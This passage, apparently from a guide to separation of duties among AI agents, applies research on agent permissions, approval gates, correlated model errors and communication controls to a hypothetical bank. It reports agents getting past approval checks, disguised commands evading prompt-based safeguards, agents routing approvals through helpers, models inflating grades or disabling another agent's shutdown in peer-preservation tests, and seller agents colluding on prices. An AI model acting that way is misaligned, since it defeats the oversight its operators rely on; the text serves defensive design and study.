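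The sum runs over the outcomes x, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition. If deletion is the only outcome considered, Operator scores 1 in the first design, Privacy and Reviewer score 1/2 each in the second, and the three agents score 1/3 each in the third. In the fourth design, all three score 1/2. These scores add up to more than 1 because each measures what an agent can do, not its share of a fixed total.

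Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding tools, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Their list had 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. Some of the results were:

| Configuration | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Average number who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with a human or AI reviewer | 597 | 1.467 |
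| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building or planning mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, default mode | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, default mode with an AI reviewer | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, mode with almost no human confirmation | 552 | 1.013 |
| The same Gemini mode with an AI reviewer | 552 | 1.993 |

Full access in Codex adds only two outcomes to those the tool can produce. Its main effect is to remove the need for a second party in 279 others, so the AI assistant can bring about every outcome alone, up from 53 per cent of them.

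OpenCode's planning mode blocks the ordinary way of editing files but leaves open other routes to the same results, so it changes how the agent works without reducing its authority. Gemini's planning mode removes such routes, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

Adding agents did not necessarily add checks. Helpers started by the main Codex assistant had the same authority as the assistant, and each could use it independently. Chen and colleagues call this replication, and they call it separation when the new participant's cooperation is required. One of OpenCode's helpers was meant for exploring code, but it could bring about everything the main agent could. If the bank adds a second Reviewer, requiring both to approve separates Reviewer's authority, while letting either one approve replicates it and gives Privacy a choice of approvers.

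The reviewers also need oversight. Codex's AI reviewer could bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes without help from the assistant it was reviewing. Chen and colleagues found that agents could get past some approval checks in Codex and OpenCode, and reported this privately to both. After getting past a check, an agent could act alone unless a further barrier limited what any command could reach, in which case it still needed the reviewer's cooperation.

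These counts cover what is possible under the rules, not how likely or harmful it is. Requiring two agents to cooperate may be safe if the two never agree, or useless if the second approves everything. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, however careless or dependent it is, and they note that people accept most permission requests. For each outcome they found possible, their count is an upper limit on how many participants must cooperate, because a route they missed could only lower it. The bank should also treat its own count of two agents as an upper limit until someone has searched seriously for a way that one could act alone.

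### A role in a prompt removes no authority

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that a simple instruction failed to stop most dangerous operations, although telling agents their roles would be much easier than changing their permissions. Jing instructed claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra to obtain explicit approval before any dangerous action, then gave each model 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1 per cent of the plainly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of those disguised to get past a check. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

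Jing counted a model that asked for confirmation as having gone ahead, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. Some of those operations would not have happened if an attentive human had been answering, so the figures are harsher than they look. But a designer relying on prompts alone has to consider the case where nobody else answers.

Jing's alternative puts the decision outside the model. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 rules, then allows the action, refuses it or asks a human, and it treats silence as refusal. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log.

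The form of the approval mattered as much as the division of roles. Each approval applies to the exact contents of what will run, and the executor accepts it only once. Jing added both conditions after tests showed that, in earlier versions, the contents could change after approval and an agent could reuse an old approval. With a second check of the contents just before execution, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of such tampering, up from 61.3 per cent. At the bank, Reviewer should likewise approve a particular list of record numbers, and the approval should lapse once Operator has used it or if anyone changes a number.

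Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could have run.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple policy gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

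Separated roles on their own let through 30.8 per cent of the attacks. Adding a sandbox, a barrier in the operating system that limits which files any program can touch, cut this to 7.7 per cent. The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals (6 of the 54 tasks), because it blocked work in some areas where the gate's rules permitted it. The bank could avoid many such refusals by making Reviewer's policy and the limits on Operator cover the same records.

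The 7.7 per cent comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, 5 succeeded (7.6 per cent), but none of them was among the 5 that the model had predicted, so the close match between the percentages is weaker confirmation than it appears. Jing also tested the sandbox more directly by running 88 attacks both with and without it, which gives better evidence that it works. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that otherwise succeeded, and no attack succeeded only when it was on.

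### When agents approve one another

Jing's study covers attacks by a single agent but not collusion among agents. It therefore doesn't answer a serious objection that Jing quotes from the firm Kovrr. Kovrr's analysis argues that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can approve theirs "by routing through each other".

An agent may start a helper and have the helper approve its request. The records then show two participants, but the first agent created the second and wrote its instructions, so one agent is still enough to carry out the action. The bank can prevent this by fixing the list of approvers in Operator's program, so that approvals from any other agent have no effect.

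In the other case, two established agents approve each other's work. Suppose the bank, to save money, abolishes Reviewer and has Privacy and Fraud approve each other's requests. Every action still takes two agents, but the two can now trade approvals indefinitely. The bank can check for this problem by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent whose requests it approves. If the arrows lead from any agent back to itself, the agents on that loop can trade approvals. With Reviewer in place, the only arrows run from Reviewer to Privacy and Fraud, so there is no loop. Requiring Fraud's consent to deletions adds an arrow from Fraud to Privacy, which is still safe as long as Privacy has no say over Fraud's requests.

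Removing the circles prevents only deals based on favours that the approval system itself creates. Reviewer has no requests of its own to trade, but another agent might still offer it something else, such as less work.

### Separating writing from running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) builds some of these separations into the software that runs the agents. The system, developed at Amazon, gives each agent a grant, a list of what it may do, along with unforgeable tokens for those powers. An agent can pass some of its powers to helpers but can never add to its own grant. A malicious instruction can change what the model tries to do, but the attempt fails if the agent lacks the token for that action.

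The central rule in L3M is that whoever writes a piece of work should not also be able to run it. The rule comes from a common protection for computer memory, which ensures that no area is both writable and executable. For example, an agent may edit the script that builds a program, but only a human can approve that script for use, and any later edit cancels the approval. Jing arrived at the same rule through testing, and L3M applies it by comparing a digital fingerprint of the contents.

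Other separations exist only if a designer sets them up. In one, a builder agent writes and compiles a program but cannot run it, while a runner agent can run the program but not change it. If an instruction corrupts the builder, the program it produces does not run until the parent agent hands it to the runner. Compiling can itself execute some code, so the builder still needs a sandbox.

Another pattern limits how much private material can leak. One agent reads private source code and has no access to the internet. A second can search the internet but cannot see the code, and receives only messages from the first. Let S be the private code, M the messages, E everything the second agent sends out, and Z the public information available to it. If E can depend on S only through M, and M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then:

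I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

The term I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H measures how much information the messages can contain. With 100 bytes of messages, at most 800 bits about the code can escape, however much the second agent sends out. The limit fails if the agents have another route, such as the timing of their messages or a shared file. L3M does not yet enforce a budget on this traffic.

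Eisenach and colleagues proved several of L3M's properties with the proof checker Lean. For instance, when a helper is created, its grant never exceeds its parent's, and under the default settings an agent cannot skip review of an action that is neither reversible nor limited in advance. These proofs cover individual checks. The claim that the whole system is safe rests on argument, not proof, and the optional patterns protect only the designers who use them.

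The experiments measured how much the restrictions reduced task performance, but did not test whether they stopped attacks or collusion. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line. In L3M, it solved 41.7 per cent with a general command line and no review, and 27.0 per cent with only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. The unrestricted tool Claude Code reached 59.5 per cent, so much of L3M's gap comes from the software around the model rather than from L3M's limits on authority.

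Adding an AI reviewer for command-line actions did not significantly change the success rate, but it increased model calls by about 85 per cent. The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" about two thirds of the time. When it objected and the exchange went to a second round, that round ended in "safe" about nine times in ten. Most of the objections may have been unfounded, or the reviewer may have been easy to persuade. The test could not distinguish between these explanations because it contained no planted attacks. The difference matters for the bank because a Reviewer that Privacy can easily persuade provides little independent check.

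### Legislators, software and judges

The bank can impose these rules because it owns every agent. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) addresses the harder case in which agents belong to different owners and nobody can inspect or instruct them all. It borrows the separation of powers from constitutional government. Agents make the rules for each project by voting, fixed software carries out the work under those rules, and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that run as written.

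The agents' law-making power has limits. Humans write the basic contracts, which no agent can change, and set the terms on which the system evaluates agents. A proposal needs five sponsors and a vote in which at least 60 per cent of agents take part. Software then checks it against the basic contracts. Every agent has a human owner on record, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. A panel of humans can freeze an agent or amend the constitution.

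Four "clerk" agents register members, run the debates, supply evidence and turn approved proposals into contracts. They cannot vote, but Ruan and Zhang assume that they are trustworthy, so the analysis leaves out coalitions that include a clerk. Ruan and Zhang calculate that the system has no defence left if most of the voting agents turn hostile and the human judges are compromised too. But if the clerk that supplies evidence were hostile, it might mislead an honest majority, and a much smaller group could then get a harmful rule through.

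The AgentCity proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. Ruan and Zhang preregistered their predictions and planned 40 simulated runs with 200 agents each to compare the full system with weaker versions, but they had not yet chosen the main model. In the full system, a simulation would stand in for the human judges. The plan includes five agents that vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest kind of bloc to detect.

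The bank can usefully separate making rules from applying them without a blockchain or a legislature. Reviewer applies the written policy, so it should not be able to edit that policy. Otherwise, Reviewer could change the policy to permit any deletion and then approve it.

### Whether an assigned character lasts

Permissions can guarantee that Reviewer takes part in a deletion, but not that it stays sceptical. Role theory, a framework in social psychology, gives a reason to doubt that it will. It holds that people's behaviour depends heavily on their role in a particular group and on what the others in that group expect. A school bully may be considerate on a basketball team, but may find it hard to become kind at school, where everyone still expects a bully.

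Language models learn from human writing and can take on many personas. If they do this the way people do, a persona that is stable in testing may shift after the agent has worked with others for a time. Reviewer might start as a strict examiner and become an obliging colleague after thousands of polite, well-argued requests from Privacy. Testing Reviewer on its own before deployment would not show this change.

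The argument relies on an analogy between models and people, but models differ from people in ways that help the designer. For example, the bank can restart Reviewer for every request with the same instructions and no memory of earlier dealings, which it could never do with a human examiner. However, Reviewer will then not notice when Privacy submits the same doubtful request for the tenth time. Operator's program can partly compensate by counting repeated requests and attaching the count to each new one.

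Even if the persona drifts, the separation of roles limits the damage. An obliging Reviewer still cannot request a deletion, carry one out or rewrite the policy, so an improper deletion can happen only if Privacy requests it and, before the seventh year, Fraud consents. If the bank had given one agent full powers and relied on Reviewer's character to restrain it, the same drift would have removed the only safeguard.

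## Choosing which models fill the roles

Separate permissions guarantee that Privacy and Reviewer both take part in a deletion. But if both run on the same model, Reviewer may approve the mistakes that Privacy makes. The bank therefore needs a Reviewer whose mistakes differ from Privacy's, and something other than a language model may do part of the job best.

### How shared errors weaken a second check

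Suppose Privacy checks each record before requesting its deletion, and Reviewer then checks it again. Each misses a fault, such as a fraud alert that should delay deletion, with probability p. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a fault with probability p². But some records are harder than others, and two agents may misread them in the same way. The correlation φ measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both agents miss exactly the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is then:

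p² + φp(1−p)

With p = 0.1, this is 1 per cent when φ = 0 and 6.4 per cent when φ = 0.6. When φ = 1, it is 10 per cent, so the second check adds nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for two checkers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. A reviewer that reduces the second term can still raise the total if it is less accurate. The table shows this with invented figures, assuming that Privacy misses 10 per cent of faults. A model family here means one developer's line of related models, such as Claude or Gemini.

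| Reviewer runs on | Reviewer misses | φ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy's own model | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| An equally accurate model from another family | 10% | 0.4 | 4.6% |
| A weaker model from another family | 20% | 0.4 | 6.8% |

### Measurements of shared failure

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports φ for a system that sorts computer-network records by how dangerous they look. Two agents classify each record, and a third decides which cases a human analyst must see. On 82,332 records, each classifier was wrong a little under 20 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8 per cent of records, but both were wrong on 13.4 per cent, 3.53 times as many. The correlation φ was 0.612. Of the system's errors, 57.2 per cent occurred when the classifiers agreed, so a rule that called the analyst only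 when the classifiers disagreed would have missed most of the errors.

One classifier combined many decision trees and the other compared each record with similar past cases, but both learned from the same data. Neither was a language model. When McDonnell and colleagues repeated the test on hospital records, φ was only about 0.28. The bank therefore can't rely on a correlation measured on another task and has to measure its own.

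*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents and varied how much the two had in common. The agents handled retail and financial tasks in sequence, and fixed code scored each agent's work. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or Google's Gemma, with 6,000 tasks for each pairing.

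| Second agent | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both, if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.916 |
| Smaller model, same company | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.747 |
| Model from another company | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.817 |

When both agents were copies of one model, they both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that defeated either. Replacing one copy with Gemma reduced joint failures only modestly. The smaller model's failures were the least correlated with the other agent's, but it failed so often that joint failures rose. Once the two agents used different models, choosing models from different companies had no reliable further effect.

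The second agent worked from the first one's output, so the first agent's failures may have caused some of the second's. But copies of the same model also failed together more than different models did in two other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's work. The models in the table are small, and stronger ones would fail less often. When Bhardwaj and colleagues put Grok 4.5 in the first position, it failed only 1.7 per cent of the tasks, but its failures still coincided with the second agent's far more often than by chance.

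### Agents that make the same choices

Copies of a model also behave alike when a task has no right answer. An early sign of this in Anthropic's experiments was that 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

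The same habit can overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon began checking the queue about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated game where agents gained by cooperating, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

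Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. At the bank, though, ten copies of Privacy would have the same instructions and the same archive. If Reviewer slowed down, all ten might resubmit their requests at once. Using a different model for Reviewer would not prevent this, so the bank should also limit how often each agent may submit requests.

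### How much another family helps

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge whether the same claims were true. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

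Adding more families runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly:

k / (1 + (k−1)φ̄)

The average correlation between pairs of judges, φ̄, was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The best single judge beat the panel on two of three sets of questions, and they were nearly level on the third. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

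Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that better models tend to share more of their errors. Different brand names are also weak evidence that models have different origins. The first paper found that two models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

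How the bank combines verdicts matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. The bank could let any reviewer block a deletion, so that one correct objection would be enough, but any mistaken objection would then block a deletion too.

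That method fails when every model misses the same fault, and how often this happens depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), the tested models all failed together on 5.2 per cent of problems in a mathematics test, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions.

### Leniency towards related models

A reviewer may also see a fault and judge it less harshly because the work resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure, because the answers from a judge's own family may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Across 9,312 judgments, in which no model judged its own output, judges from all four families tested gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Much of the effect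 was associated with how predictable the judge found the text.

Clear rules may not stop judges from being lenient toward their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could verify, yet some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass failed work when it was their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, and judges placed their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. This average includes each judge's own answer, so it can't show how much judges favour the other model in their family.

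Not every model shows the bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges favoured their own families after an adjustment for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. These judges scored answers rather than approving requests, so the bank should test the models it is considering for leniency.

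A separate Reviewer with its own context has an advantage over asking Privacy to check itself, even if both use the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different positions in a conversation. Models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction. Presenting the action in a new conversation largely avoided the bias, and merely telling a model that it had written the action had little effect on its ratings.

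### Protecting another agent from shutdown

Reviewers may also distort a verdict because of what it will do to the agent under review. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models on tasks whose honest completion would lead to another model's shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade a company run by another agent. The accounts called for the lowest grade, which would trigger the shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent, but all eight sometimes did, for example by inflating scores or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often when records described the other agent as a cooperative partner.

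Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team did not know the cause.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested a version that replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected the person about as strongly as the agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI models and suggests that a Reviewer from another family might still protect Privacy.

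The bank can instead withhold information that could prompt it. Reviewer should not learn who made a request, how well the two have worked together, or what happens to an agent whose requests often fail. Restarting Reviewer without memory already removes some of this information.

### Four kinds of second check

**A model from another family** helps most when it is at least as capable as the one it checks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by Claude. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining two model families. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing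 in a fresh session, and was worse at reviewing code.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) similarly found that results depended on the models used. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5's review of its own programs raised it to 84.5 per cent at lower cost. No reviewer improved Claude's programs.

**Different information** can reveal a mistake that a second reading of the same text would miss. Even an excellent Reviewer won't notice that Privacy copied a closing date wrongly if it sees only Privacy's request. The benefit depends on how the reviewer uses the information. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a reviewing agent that could run programs accepted none of 157 faulty ones but rejected 18.2 per cent of 143 correct ones. In nearly all the sessions where it ran anything, it tested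 only its own corrected version of the program, so its perfect record on faulty programs is poor evidence that running code helped.

**A fixed program** suits any rule that the bank can state exactly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code tends to repeat the writer's errors, and that a machine-checkable specification should come before such review. A fixed program costs little to run, and Privacy's arguments can't change its output. But if an engineer encodes the law wrongly, the program will make the same mistake on every record. It also can't judge whether an old transaction matters to an investigation.

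**A person** probably brings the most independent judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures don't show how closely a person's errors would correlate with a model's. But people are slow and expensive, and a clerk who faces thousands of requests may start approving them without reading them.

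### The bank's Reviewer

The bank should combine these checks, because its requests raise different kinds of questions. A fixed program can first reject any request with the wrong dates, an unknown record number or an alert that must delay deletion under the policy. The program should read these facts from the bank's own register rather than from Privacy's request.

Reviewer then handles questions that need interpretation, such as whether a customer's letter amounts to a request for erasure. It should read the letter itself and reach a provisional verdict before reading Privacy's argument. A person should decide contested erasure requests, because they are few and a wrong deletion is permanent. That person should also check a random sample of requests on which the agents agreed, since the agents may have made the same mistake.

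The bank should prefer a model for Reviewer from a family that neither Privacy nor Fraud uses. If Reviewer shared a family with Fraud alone, any leniency would favour one department. If the bank can afford only two families, Privacy and Fraud can share one and Reviewer can use the other. This keeps Reviewer neutral, but it weakens Fraud's consent as a check on Privacy, because both may misread the same record.

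The bank should still give model family less weight than performance. It can test each candidate on old requests whose correct outcomes are known, and count the faults that both the candidate and Privacy miss. It should also count the proper deletions that the candidate refuses, because a Reviewer that wrongly refused 18 per cent of them would leave many records in the archive past the seven-year limit.

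Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for cases where nobody knows the correct outcomes. The bank asks both models, separately, whether an account closed at least five years ago and whether it closed less than five years ago. If both models answer yes to both questions, the bank knows they share an error without looking up the date. The test misses a shared error when both models confidently accept only the false statement, so a clean result does not show that their errors are independent.

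The bank should repeat these comparisons whenever a supplier updates a model, and occasionally even when no supplier has announced a change. The original peer-preservation researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got different results from the ones they had published.

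## Deciding which agents may communicate

A well-chosen Reviewer is still a weak check if Privacy and Fraud can settle matters between themselves before any request reaches it. The bank therefore has to decide which agents may exchange messages, what they may discuss, and who can read the messages. It also has to consider channels other than messages. A channel is any route by which one agent can pass information to another, including shared files and visible actions.

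### Drawing the graph

The function C, which records who may message whom, is easier to check as a drawing. Huang and colleagues define a communication graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from agent i to agent j whenever C(i, j, t) = 1. The arrows have a direction because one agent may need to report to another without receiving replies. The graph can change with the time t, so a designer can open a channel for one task and close it afterwards.

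With n agents there are n(n−1) possible arrows. The bank's four agents have 12, but if it runs ten copies of Privacy it has 13 agents and 156 possible arrows. It is safer to start with none and add what the work needs than to start with all of them and look for the dangerous ones. For each task, the designer asks what an agent must know that only another agent can tell it, draws that arrow and writes the reason beside it. Each channel then gets one of three settings:

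- **Open:** all the agents and the overseer can read the messages.
- **Logged:** only the two agents can read the messages, but software outside their control keeps a copy for the overseer.
- **Attended:** a message goes through only while the overseer is present and allows it.

Open channels make scrutiny easier, but they also give the other agents more information they can use to coordinate. Attended channels offer the closest control, but the bank should have only a few because they take up the officer's time.

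Each communication link also gives the sender a way to mislead the recipient. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have detected the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

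### The bank's six pairs

| Pair | Setting | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Reviewer | Logged | Requests on a fixed form, and verdicts with a reason from a fixed list |
| Fraud and Reviewer | Logged | The same |
| Privacy and Fraud | Logged | Offers about dates and groups of records |
| Reviewer and Operator | Open | Approved record numbers, and confirmation of each deletion |
| Fraud and Operator | Attended | Emergency holds on approved deletions |
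| Privacy and Operator | No channel | Nothing |

Operator's program can read Privacy's request and Fraud's consent from the request log, so neither agent normally needs to message Operator. Reviewer's list of approvals can be open to the other agents because it leaves them nothing to negotiate, and one of them may spot a record that should not be on it.

If Fraud learns after an approval that the police have opened a case, it needs a quick way to stop the deletion. The records officer has to attend because Fraud could otherwise use repeated holds to keep a record past the seventh year.

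The Privacy and Fraud agents have good reasons to talk, such as arranging the weekly batch or working out a trade to propose to their departments. But neither agent represents the customers, whom the written policy is meant to protect, and a bargain that suits both agents can break that policy.

Suppose the policy entitles every customer who asks for early erasure to a decision on the facts. Fraud offers to consent to 50 early deletions a week if Privacy submits no more than 50. If Privacy accepts, each deletion has a valid request, Fraud's consent and Reviewer's approval, so Operator finds nothing wrong. The 51st customer's record stays in the archive because of the quota. Reviewer cannot notice this because it sees only the requests Privacy submits, one at a time.

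The agents may bargain only on a logged channel, so that the officer can compare their agreements with the policy and notice any that break it. The officer needn't attend every exchange about scheduling, but should read each one that ends in an agreement. No agreement should take effect until it is in the log. This review catches only bargains that the agents state plainly. A form with fixed fields for the group of records, the date and the concession offered in return leaves less room to hide anything else.

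### An information barrier that depends on past access

Agents can also pass on what they have read, so the bank has to control what they read as well as the messages they send. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models a rule for financial analysts, who may not advise a company if they hold inside information about its competitor. Under this rule, what an analyst may read next depends on what they have already read.

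Suppose the bank keeps a pool of general-purpose helper agents that draft documents. Its files include the privacy department's negotiating brief, which states the least it would accept, and a similar brief from the fraud department. They also include bids from two competing firms, Alder and Birch, to host the archive. The model works as follows:

1. Put every file in a dataset belonging to one owner, and put the datasets of competing owners in one conflict class. Here the two briefs form one class and the two bids another.
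2. Keep a table N with a row for each agent and a column for each file. Every cell starts as false, and N(u, r) becomes true once agent u has accessed file r.
3. Let an agent with no history read any file it likes.
4. After that, let agent u read file r only if every file c in its history meets the condition x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r, where x is a file's conflict class and y its dataset. In words, each earlier file must come from a different class or from the same dataset.
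5. Let an agent write to a file only if it may read that file and cannot read confidential material in any other dataset.

A helper might make these attempts, in order:

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Privacy's brief | Allowed | The helper has no history |
| Read Alder's bid | Allowed | It is in a different conflict class |
| Read Fraud's brief | Refused | The helper has read the opposing brief |
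| Read Birch's bid | Refused | The helper has read the competing bid |
| Write in Alder's file | Refused | The helper can also read Privacy's brief |

If the helper had started with Fraud's brief, the same rule would have barred it from Privacy's.

The rule on writing prevents an indirect leak. Without it, the helper could copy Privacy's terms into Alder's file, where a second helper that had read Fraud's brief might find them, without either helper breaking the rule on reading. Brewer and Nash exempt sanitised information, which is disguised so that nobody can tell whose it is. They assume such disguise is possible.

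They also prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are datasets in its largest conflict class, so the bank needs at least two helpers. Two may not be enough if the helpers choose what to read first, because both might start with Privacy's brief and leave nobody able to read Fraud's. The bank should therefore assign each helper's first brief.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that the rule on writing makes the model unworkable, because anyone who has read confidential files from two datasets can no longer write anything. To fix this, Sandhu distinguishes a person from the programs running on their behalf. A person's label lists every dataset they have read, and it can only grow. Each program has a fixed label that may cover only part of the person's. A program cleared only for Alder's bid can write in Alder's file, even if its user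 has also read Privacy's brief.

Sandhu trusts the user not to carry secrets from one program to another, since a dishonest consultant could disclose them by telephone anyway. The bank has less reason to trust an agent this way. However, separate runs of an agent share no memory unless software supplies it, so the bank can block information from passing between runs, which it could not do within one person's memory.

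### Copies and erased memory

The model fails if each copy of an agent starts with an empty history. Brewer and Nash warn of the equivalent mistake with people. If each process that a user starts has its own history, the user can read two competitors' files through two processes. Similarly, one copy of a helper could read Privacy's brief and another could read Fraud's, without either copy's history showing a conflict, and the two could then share what they had read.

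The system should therefore keep a single access history for each group of agents that can pass information to one another. A new copy that starts with another agent's context must also inherit that agent's access history.

Before opening a channel between agents, the designer can use Sandhu's labels to test whether it should be allowed. The designer combines the agents' labels and refuses the channel if the result contains two datasets from the same conflict class. A helper that has read Privacy's brief may talk to one that has read only Alder's bid, but not to one that has read Fraud's brief. A helper that has read nothing may talk to either side, but not to both, because it could then carry messages between them.

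This test would bar any channel between Privacy and Fraud, since each has read its own department's brief. The bank has to make an exception for offers on the fixed form, which contain only what a department is willing to reveal. The officer can then also use the log to check that the agents have shared nothing else from the briefs.

Erasing an agent's memory is harder to judge. People cannot forget on demand, so Sandhu's labels never shrink, and someone who has seen relevant files elsewhere should start with a label that records this. But an agent restarted with only its original instructions no longer has the brief in its context. The bank could then clear the agent's history, provided the agent cannot read any notes, drafts or messages written since it saw the brief. The bank also should not have trained the model on records of that work, because the model might retain some of the contents.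 If the bank cannot confirm all this, it should keep the history. It should also store the table where no agent can edit it, because an agent could otherwise erase the record of its access while keeping the information.

### How sellers coordinated without messages

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents acting as sellers agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel, and matched prices through a public board when they did not. The game followed Bertrand's model of competition, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller, so rivals should undercut one another until the price is close to cost. One agent with a private channel instead wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate.

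The sellers could manage without messages because the board supplied what a cartel needs. On Huang and colleagues' definition, collusion requires that sellers earn more together than they would by competing, and that none gains by breaking ranks once the others respond. Suppose n sellers share a profit of π each round at a high price. A seller that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of π once, and then earns nothing because the others cut their prices too. If each seller values next round's profit at γ times this round's, staying at the high price pays when:

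(π/n) / (1−γ) ≥ π, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

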